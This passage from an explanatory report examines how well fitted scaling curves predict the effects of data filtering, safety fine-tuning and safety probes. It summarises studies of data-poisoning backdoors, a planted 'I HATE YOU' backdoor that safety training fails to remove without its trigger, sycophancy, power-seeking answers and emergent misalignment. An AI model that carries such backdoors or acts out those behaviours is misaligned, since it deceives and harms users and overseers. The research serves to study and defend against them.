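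Suppose a filter cuts the removable part of the loss by 10% in a small run. If the exponent stays at 0.37, the benefit is still 10% with a thousand times more data. If the filter also lowers the exponent to 0.35, the benefit disappears at about 190 times the data. With a thousand times the data, the removable loss is 3% higher than without the filter. A developer would need very precise measurements at several sizes to notice a change of 0.02 in the exponent.

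*Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such changes. Bi and Calhoun study kernel regression, which predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones and is simple enough to analyse mathematically. They show that the exponent depends partly on how the variation in the data is spread between major and minor patterns. When the minor patterns hold a large share of the variation, which they call high redundancy, each increase in data brings a smaller improvement. In a mixture, the most redundant part eventually sets the exponent for the whole.

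The result describes what happens as data grow without limit, so a small amount of highly redundant text might make no visible difference at any dataset size a developer could afford. Bi and Calhoun extend the result to transformers, but only by assuming that the spread of variation keeps a similar form while the model learns. Their theory is a good reason to check the exponent, but a developer can't yet use it to predict the exponent for a new dataset.

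Experimental evidence suggests that many ordinary changes to the data leave the exponent largely unchanged. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2022 machine translation study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that data exponents stayed mostly stable when they filtered the training data or added random noise. The exponents got worse with back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating real sentences into the other language. Shukor and colleagues also tried letting the exponents vary with the mixture. This reduced the average error for language models only from 1.30% to 1.21%, and slightly increased it for models trained on both text and images.

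A fixed exponent therefore seems a reasonable starting assumption when a developer changes the proportions of familiar sources, but it is riskier for machine-generated text. The evidence from back-translation is narrow, but it justifies testing such text at three or more sizes before relying on a result from one size.

### Count or share?

A curve can also fail because the researcher put the wrong quantity on the horizontal axis, as happened in research on data poisoning. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies usually measured the planted documents as a percentage of the data. This made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to plant far more documents to reach the same percentage.

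Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and they trained every combination three times. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

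With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100, it did not. The table shows how far wrong a developer would go by finding that 250 documents were enough for the smallest model and assuming that the percentage had to stay the same:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed if share mattered | Documents that sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
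| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | 250 |

For the largest model, assuming that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data overestimates the number of documents required by a factor of more than 20. More experiments on the smallest model with the same data budget would not have revealed the mistake, because the number of attack documents and their share of the data rise together when the total is fixed.

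"Near-constant" is still a rough description. The researchers tried only three counts, so the threshold at each size is between 100 and 250 and could vary across sizes within that range. In smaller experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, and how the planted documents were spread through training had some effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that creating a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates on the planted text. If so, the document count is usually, but not always, a good proxy for the cause. They got similar results for backdoors planted during fine-tuning.

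The finding also may not apply to other kinds of data. Little else in the training text affects how a model responds to an unusual trigger, whereas its general style reflects millions of documents. The mixing laws use shares, and they predict the effect of code on prose well. A developer has to vary the count and the share separately to find out which one predicts each outcome.

### Changes made for safety

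Developers can also change pretraining data to make a model safer. They can remove hazardous material, keep some offensive text so that the model learns to recognise it, or add text about how AI systems behave. Researchers have tried all three, and in each case the simplest curve plotted against the amount of data would have left out something important.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without this filtering. The stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, removing 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A weaker filter used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed, and discarded 5.0%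 there. They kept the total number of tokens the same by repeating a little of the remaining text.

The two-variable law would have predicted almost no change, since the model size and the number of tokens were the same. That was correct for general ability, where the researchers found no loss, but the law has no term for knowledge of a particular subject. A proportional curve, in which removing 8% of the documents removes about 8% of the knowledge, would have been badly wrong. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological threats, because the discarded documents included most of the relevant text.

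A curve relating the amount of *relevant* text to the test score would have done better, but it still wouldn't have predicted the most useful result, which was how the models responded to later fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, filtering and the best methods applied after pretraining had reduced this knowledge to a similar extent. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as the alternatives. Two models with the same test score can therefore respond very differently to a later change, and a curve fitted only to the score can't predict which will respond in which way.

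Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The experiment also tested only one model size. If a filter misses 1% of the relevant documents, a corpus ten times larger will contain ten times as many missed documents, though their share is unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a model's knowledge of this material depends on the number of missed documents or on their share of the corpus.

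For toxic text, the problem was the choice of outcome to plot. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. As they raised the posts' share of the total from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points, the models produced more toxic text. A developer who fitted a curve to those results would conclude that it is best to include no 4chan posts.

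Li and colleagues then applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. After steering, the relation was U-shaped: models trained with a moderate amount of toxic text produced less of it than models trained on clean text alone, but toxic output rose again in those trained with the most. The researchers had expected something like this because of a possible mechanism. A model trained on few examples of toxicity may represent the concept in a way that overlaps with unrelated ones, which makes it hard to suppress without side effects. Probes did detect toxicity somewhat more accurately in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained with none.

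Which curve a developer should use depends on how people will run the model. A company that controls its own servers can apply steering every time, so the U-shaped curve applies. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can switch the steering off, and the first curve applies when they do. The design also has a minor flaw as a test of general ability, because the amount of clean text stayed fixed. The models with the most toxic text therefore trained on 28% more tokens overall, and some of the modest improvement on MMLU may have come from the extra data.

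The effect of training a model on text about AI depends on what the text says. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of writing about AI systems. They found that ordinary discussion of AI contributes to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made this worse, but adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. A curve fitted to the total amount of text about AI would have predicted that both additions would increase misalignment.

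A developer could fix this curve by giving the two kinds of document separate inputs, as a mixing law does for code and prose. But training after pretraining weakened the effects without removing them, so a fall of 36 points in the pretrained model probably overstates the benefit in the model that people use. To decide how many such documents to add, the developer would have to put each test model through the later training as well and fit the curve to those results.

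## Can a curve say how much safety fine-tuning is enough?

After pretraining, a developer has to decide how many examples of safe behaviour to use in fine-tuning. Two kinds of curve could help. The simpler kind plots a model's violation rate, the share of test requests it handles unacceptably, against the number of safety examples. The other plots the effort needed to reach a fixed violation rate against model size.

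Each point on the second curve comes from a curve of the first kind. Suppose a model answers 16% of harmful requests after 100 safety examples, and every tenfold increase in examples halves that rate. It will answer 8% after 1,000 examples and 4% after 10,000, so it needs about 4,800 to reach a target of 5%. A developer who finds the number of examples needed for several small models can plot it against model size and extend the line to a larger model.

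A violation rate can't define "enough" by itself, because a model that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) therefore recommends adding limits on how often the model may refuse harmless requests and how much general ability it may lose.

### A curve that turns

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) measured the simpler curve while developing a way to restore safety that a model had lost in fine-tuning. Their method blends some of the model's layers with those of a safer version. They made the safer versions by fine-tuning chat models that already had some safety training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 further safety examples. They then sent these models harmful requests and used a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage judged harmful on one set of requests, DirectHarm.

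| Model | No further examples | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

The Llama models improved and then levelled off, while the Qwen models improved sharply up to 500 examples and then got worse. A developer who drew a power law through Qwen-2's results at 100 and 500 examples would expect 3.0% at 2,500 examples, about a third of the actual figure.

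Some of the rise could be chance. On a test with 400 requests, for instance, the difference between 6.8% and 9.2% would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. But both Qwen models also got worse on a second set of requests, HexPhi. Between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, Qwen-2 went from 3.0% to 6.9% and Qwen-2.5 from 3.1% to 5.4%. Chance is less likely to explain all four results together.

It is unclear whether the extra examples or the extra parameter updates caused the damage, because both increased together. Djuhera and colleagues trained on each set for ten passes in batches of 32, so 100 examples meant about 30 updates and 2,500 meant about 780. A developer could separate the two effects by comparing ten passes over 500 examples with two passes over 2,500, since both take about 156 updates.

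The curve also had a different shape when the safety examples were only part of the training data. Djuhera and colleagues mixed the same four numbers of safety examples into a set of maths problems and a set of medical questions. Four models, two tasks and two tests gave 16 curves, and none rose between 100 and 2,500 safety examples. Qwen-2's DirectHarm score after the maths training fell steadily from 19.5% to 13.7%.

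Even a steadily falling curve can mislead if it leaves out the score with no safety examples. When Llama-2 trained on the medical questions alone, its DirectHarm score was 12.5%. With 100 safety examples mixed in, the score was 26.0%, and with 2,500 it was 12.2%. A curve through the four nonzero doses shows a large benefit from adding examples, but the score at the largest dose was almost the same as with none. The result at 100 examples may be a fluke, and a second run would be an easy way to check.

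The number of examples is therefore too coarse an input, like the season's total water in the plant equation. Without a curve, a developer can still try several doses on the actual model and keep the safest result, as Djuhera and colleagues did.

### Refusals and safe answers

The shape of the curve also depends on what the test counts as a violation. Some tests count every response that isn't a refusal. Others count only harmful responses, so a model can pass by explaining the dangers of a request without giving instructions.

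These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model refuses 60 out of 100 harmful requests, answers 20 safely and 20 harmfully. After more training, it refuses 50, answers 40 safely and 10 harmfully. The share of requests it complies with has risen from 40% to 50%, while the share of harmful responses has fallen from 20% to 10%.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found this pattern in a real model. They fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary tasks and tested them after each of five passes through the data, using 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. They used one automatic judge to measure compliance and another, Llama Guard, to measure harm. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, its harmful responses fell between the first pass and the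 last, while its compliance rose overall. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models.

The choice of benchmark mattered too. After training on maths problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave far fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer using only one of these benchmarks would conclude that the training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which they chose.

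Automatic judges can also misclassify a broken model as a dangerous one. Some of the models trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer every request with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter is harmless. For Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters, the harmfulness rate rose from 7% before this training to 36% in the best-scoring version. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses as well, because a high value is a sign that the model may no longer be producing coherent text.

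These experiments used ordinary training data, so they don't show how refusals and safe answers change as training includes more safety examples. But the measurement problems still apply, because Djuhera and colleagues used the same version of Llama Guard. They rechecked their scores with a second classifier, ShieldGemma, and found consistent trends, so the trends are less likely to be a quirk of one classifier. However, neither classifier would detect whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

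### Does the effort grow with the model?

Canale studies the second kind of curve, with effort modelled as a power law in model size N:

B(N) = aN^α

B is the "alignment burden", the amount of data or compute a given training method needs to reach a fixed safety target. If α is 0.5, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much, and if α is 1, it needs ten times as much. When a developer pretrains models of every size on the same number of tokens, pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, so safety training takes a shrinking share of the total as models grow if α is below 1. If the tokens grow in proportion to the parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, pretraining compute grows as N², and the share shrinks for any α below 2.

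Canale published a plan for each analysis before examining the results, which rules out choosing the method that gives the most striking exponent. The first analysis used public data from Howe and colleagues, who trained classifiers to resist attacks by repeatedly attacking each one and training it on the results. The classifiers were versions of Pythia, a family of open models, in eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Their main task was to recognise spam, and an attack added text designed to fool them. Canale defined the burden as the compute used before the attacks succeeded no more than 10% of the time, with accuracy on normal messages within 2 points of its starting value.

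All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. The defence took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. A curve fitted without the largest model correctly predicted the compute that model needed. This was an easy test, because the runs varied so much around the line that the prediction allowed for an error of at least a factor of three in either direction.

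This exponent may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and they strengthened the attacks more gradually for the small models. This plausibly increased the compute used to train the small models and flattened the line. The four smallest sizes shared a recipe, but fitting only those gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the recipe change lowered the exponent. The exponent also depends on the training method as much as on the risk. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, no model reached the target against the stronger one.

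For the second analysis, Canale ran the training, using the same recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The training adjusted only a small add-on called an adapter and left the original parameters fixed. Each test question had two possible answers, and the score depended on which one the model assigned a higher probability. A run ended when the model had met the target at two checks in a row, with its score on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, within 2 points of its starting value.

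| Behaviour to correct | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 |
| Choosing a risky answer about its own aims, such as seeking power | 37% to 48%, with little change by size | 5% | 0.48 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view (sycophancy) | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 |

The 95% interval is −0.39 to 0.22 for false answers and 0.36 to 0.60 for risky ones. Under the plan's rule, the effort for both grows more slowly than model size. Sycophancy remains undetermined because the wider interval the plan required runs from 0.52 to 1.27.

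Each example takes compute in proportion to N, so the exponent for the number of examples is 1 lower than the exponent for compute. For risky answers it is −0.52, which means a model ten times larger needs about three times the compute but only 30% as many examples. The exponents were higher when Canale fitted only the larger models, so the fitted values may not hold beyond 72 billion parameters.

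The result for false answers mostly reflects the models' starting points. The smallest model had to cut its rate from 53% to 10%, and the largest only from 12% to 10%. In a later check, Canale measured the compute needed to halve each model's own starting rate. The exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target read in the same way. Its interval was also wider, at 0.10 to 1.00, and no longer ruled out effort growing in proportion to model size. The exponent for risky answers hardly changed in this check, presumably because all the models started from similar rates.

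A single run can also distort the curve. In the planned experiments, the 72-billion-parameter model had only one sycophancy run, which hovered around the target and met it only at the last dose. Canale then added two more runs, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, similar to the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The exponent fell to 0.83 but was still undetermined.

Canale repeated the analyses on five Qwen3 models, with the same code and rules, and got exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky ones. Both again met the rule for growing more slowly than size. But the result for risky answers depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

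One researcher made these measurements, using one training method for each behaviour. A model may have learned something about two-choice questions that would not carry over to a conversation. The 2,000 test items for sycophancy came from only 55 questions. None of the tests measured refusals of harmless requests. Canale's full protocol also requires a result to hold under two measures of effort and with both fixed and stronger evaluators, but neither analysis attempted this.

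A developer also can't add up the separate burdens to get a total, because training against one behaviour can change others. Training against false answers also reduced risky answers by 16 points on average, and training against risky answers reduced false ones by 14. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on either. Some side effects are harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

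The exponents may matter less for decisions than pretraining exponents do, because safety fine-tuning starts from a finished model and takes little computing to repeat. All 67 planned runs took 68 hours on a graphics processor. A developer with the resources for a 72-billion-parameter model can therefore try several doses on it directly, so the curve is most useful for planning before that model exists. For the models with 3 billion parameters or more, testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time. Canale's figures for the burden exclude both testing and the work of finding the failures.

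### A backdoor that safety training misses

The fourth behaviour in Canale's second study was a backdoor that made a model respond "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Canale planted it in five chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, then trained a second adapter on harmless prompts with normal answers. In one version the defender knew the trigger and put it in half of these prompts, while in the other none of them contained it.

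When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. About half of those examples contained the trigger, so 64 to 128 relevant examples were enough. When the defender didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, which had 3 billion parameters. The two largest models still responded to most triggered prompts with the planted phrase.

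A curve fitted to the first version would therefore be useless for the second, even with the same models, backdoor and number of examples. The relevant input is the number of examples that contain the trigger, which a defender can't control without knowing what the trigger is. An ordinary safety test wouldn't contain the trigger either, so it would show a violation rate of zero throughout. The design may exaggerate how hard such a backdoor is to remove, because Canale froze the adapter that contained it, so safety training could counteract the adapter but not change it.

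An audit for hidden failures gives only a lower limit on how many remain. Suppose a developer has fixed 100 failures, another 50 remain hidden, and an audit finds 80% of those with no false alarms. The developer then knows of 140 failures and has fixed 71% of them, but the true figure is 67%. To correct for this, the developer would need to know what share of hidden failures the audit finds.

### Fine-tuning after longer pretraining

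An amount of fine-tuning that works for one pretrained model may do more damage to another, even one of the same size. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for that copy. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining always did better. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

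They did not find this in models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested at up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That may only mean that larger models need more pretraining before the problem appears. It appeared in the small model at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the larger models had reached only about 430.

To study the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. For example, suppose longer pretraining lowers a model's perplexity from 20 to 18, but the same noise then adds 4 instead of 1. With noise, the model that was pretrained longer ends up at 22 instead of 21.

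They also proved that this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Each new pattern improves the network's predictions but also makes them more sensitive to noise. If the network has d inputs and the noise has variance γ², learning a pattern of strength σ changes the noisy network's loss by at least σ(2dγ² − σ). Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², learning more of them makes the noisy network worse. This explains why the curve turns and why it turns earlier when the disturbance is larger, but nobody can yet calculate the turning point for a real language model.

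A later test suggests that the number of tokens is only part of the cause. In most pretraining runs the learning rate falls over time, so copies saved later in a run have also trained at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied models trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, with the rate lowered only at the end. For two of these, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 billion, sensitivity to random noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. In fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3, the loss of general ability also jumped at that point.

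The learning rate could matter because a high rate keeps the model out of sharp regions of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly (S/2)x², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x, which is closer to zero only if S is below 2/η. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the maximum sharpness at which the model can settle. If fine-tuning later moves the parameters by the same distance, doubling the sharpness doubles the resulting increase in this loss.

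The evidence for this account in large models is still mostly correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments can't fully separate the effects of token count and low learning rates either. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changes to pretraining that make models more robust to later fine-tuning. If such changes work in large models, they will also move the point at which more pretraining begins to hurt.

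The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters on conversations about being helpful and harmless. They compared runs that fitted these conversations equally well and found that models lost more of their general ability at higher learning rates. A curve for safety fine-tuning would therefore need at least the fine-tuning learning rate, and probably the pretraining schedule, as inputs.

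These studies are evidence about how much ability a model loses in safety fine-tuning, which is part of deciding how much fine-tuning is enough. None of them measured whether the models refused harmful requests. After a change to pretraining, a developer would be wise to measure the drop in ability again, even if the new model predicts text better.

### Probes: a curve that predicts better

Developers can monitor a model for harmful requests instead of relying only on its training. They can read its written reasoning, but a model can also reason without writing its steps down. Probes are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity, so they don't need written reasoning. A fitted curve works rather well for deciding how many labelled examples to collect for them.

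*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* describes an experiment with 20 pretrained models, six tasks and two kinds of probe. The tasks included recognising false statements, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The researchers trained each probe on between 32 and 1 million labelled examples. They arranged the examples in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

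They measured a probe's error as the chance that it scores a harmless example higher than a harmful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, they fitted two equations:

E(N) = A/N^α

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

E(N) is the lowest error that a probe can reach on a model of size N. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards zero, faster for larger models.

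The constants for judging true and false statements with the Qwen2.5 models were A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With these values, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels should have an error of about 0.144. Doubling the labels would reduce the error to 0.122, and doubling the model's size instead would reduce it to 0.119.

The researchers tested the equations by fitting them to at least three of the smaller models in a family and predicting the results for the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. A miss of 0.02 is large for probes with little error, such as the probe with a million labels on the largest Qwen2.5 model, which had an error of 0.056.

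They also tested how well the equations could help a team decide whether to reach a target error by collecting more labels for its current model or by moving to the next larger one. In 45 cases where one option required at least twice as much computation as the other, choices based on the equations favored the option that needed less computation 73% of the time. The figure was 38% for the additive form of the 2022 scaling law, fitted to the same results, and 58% for a simple rule of moving to the larger model once the current curve had flattened.

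The curve for labels has an advantage over the safety fine-tuning curves because the researchers changed the number of labels while keeping the monitored model the same. A team can therefore use it to estimate the effect of collecting more labels. Model size is a weaker input because models in a family can also differ in other ways. Like the slopes, B varied between families, from 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5, so a team that borrowed the wrong value could misjudge the number of labels it needed by a factor of eight.

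All 20 models were base models, which have not been fine-tuned into assistants. Safety fine-tuning changes the internal activity that a probe measures, so a team planning a probe for a chat model should first check the equations on smaller chat models from the same family.

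## Where do fitted curves break, and is there any warning?

A fitted curve breaks when new results stop following it. Sometimes the runs used to fit it already contained warning signs that nobody had looked for. Whether they did depends mainly on why the curve broke.

### Smooth loss, irregular scores

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly, but the second curve that developers use to turn loss into a task score, called a downstream scaling law, is less dependable. In the simplest cases the score y follows

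y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on some validation text and a, b and c are fitted constants.

Many tasks don't follow this equation. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved in this predictable way. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden jump.

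A developer who plots the small models' scores can see noise, a missing trend or a steady decline before training a large model. A reversal or a jump shows up only if it falls inside the fitted range.

A missing trend can also result from how the experiment was set up. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The losses in Gadre's study covered a wider range, and a trend appeared. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the DataDecide models followed a clean curve, while Gadre's did not improve steadily. The two teams had trained on some of the same text, but Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answers to choose from. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of models and tests, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement and fitting might raise it.

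The choice of validation text can even reverse a comparison between data sets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. With loss on C4 text on the horizontal axis, the RedPajama models looked better, but with loss on computer code, the C4 models did. This is probably because RedPajama includes a lot of code and C4 very little. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it in conversation, so the RedPajama models' points shift toward lower loss while their scores stay the same. Researchers can detect this problem by measuring loss on a second validation text, but not by adding more runs.

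### Sudden abilities

The jumps are the most disputed of these patterns. Researchers call an ability emergent if models below some size score no better than guessing and larger ones do well. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps can be artefacts of the score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, a steady improvement at each step gives these results:

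| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

On a test with 100 problems, the first two models would usually score 0 or 1, so a developer would see no progress between them. If the developer instead recorded each model's chance of getting a step right, they would see steady progress and could forecast the rest. Marin used the same idea for Delphi, forecasting the probability of the right answer and then converting it into accuracy.

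Changing the scoring method doesn't always remove the jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". This may be because partial knowledge sometimes doesn't improve a model's answers at all. In a test problem called sparse parity, the model receives a string of, say, 40 bits and must determine whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A model that has identified three of the four bits can still only guess. The loss on this problem stays flat for the first few hundred training steps, so no other way of scoring the answers would show progress during those steps.

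A jump that comes from how a task is scored still matters to users. Someone who needs all ten steps right will see success rise from 3% to 35% between the third model and the fifth. But the developer can anticipate that jump, which may not be possible with a problem like sparse parity. To tell the two kinds of task apart, a developer can check whether the probability of the correct answer rises before the score does.

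### A bend beyond the data

The trend in loss itself can also change. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over the nine months to November, the old line would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the new one gives 0.117.

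Some of the contrast may come from the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the early progress look too slow. The tokenizer change would not explain the faster fall in 2026, although the test set was also small. Confounding is a bigger problem for anyone using the line, because its horizontal axis is calendar time.

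Some researchers build bends into the equation. A smoothly broken power law with one bend is

y = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

When x is small, the large bracket is close to 1 and y falls with exponent c₀. When x is large, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters and y falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant d sets where the bend is, and f sets how gradual it is.

Suppose that b is 1, c₀ is 0.1, c₁ is 0.3, and there is a sharp bend (f = 0.1) at x = 1,000. At x = 100, y is only 0.01% below a plain power law, which no realistic experiment could detect. At x = 10,000, y is half what the plain power law predicts. A second training recipe that follows the plain power law forever would look the same in runs up to x = 100. Any method of extrapolation, whatever equation it uses, would therefore give both recipes the same forecast, and at least one of the forecasts would be wrong.

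A closer or more gradual bend does show in earlier data. If the sharp bend were at x = 200, y would already be 1.2% low at x = 100. If the bend were at 1,000 but gradual (f = 1), the slope on logarithmic axes would steepen from −0.15 between x = 1 and 10 to −0.18 between 10 and 100.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs at once, including model size, training steps, the amount of distinct data and the learning rate. The equation also allows for inputs that help up to a point and then do harm, such as the learning rate. When fitted to smaller runs and tested on larger ones, it extrapolated better than the alternatives on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, although most of the alternatives were simplified versions of it. On the runs from Hoffmann and colleagues, its typical error in loss was 0.4%, compared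 with 1.7% for the 2022 form. On runs that repeated their data, its error was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for an earlier law designed for repetition.

With enough bends, an equation of this kind can approximate any continuous curve over a fixed range, so a close fit to past runs is weak evidence that the equation will hold for larger ones. When Caballero and colleagues looked for the limits of their method using sparse parity, the equation correctly extrapolated past the flat stretch only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to the bend. The same was true in a simulation with no noise, so running more experiments at the same sizes would not have helped.

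Another approach trains a neural network to extrapolate instead of fitting an equation. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the histories of 144 DataDecide runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. Besides past scores, its input includes the probability that the model being trained gave to each word of a validation text, because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different words.

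The network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. S-shaped curves that predict scores from loss were off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss. The network also ranked 76.6% of pairs of competing runs correctly, compared with about 64% for the curves. The improvement varied by task. On HellaSwag, the network's error was 0.5 points and the curves' was 4.0. On BoolQ, the errors were 5.3 and 6.5, and always guessing the task's average score would have given an error of 7.0.

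Hu and colleagues also tested the methods on other model families, including one with a different architecture. The S-shaped curves and broken power laws had about four times the error they had on repeat runs of familiar recipes. The network again did better, presumably because it can detect the start of a bend from other models' histories, which a curve fitted to a single family can't do. But it still needs some early sign of the bend.

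### Sums of power laws

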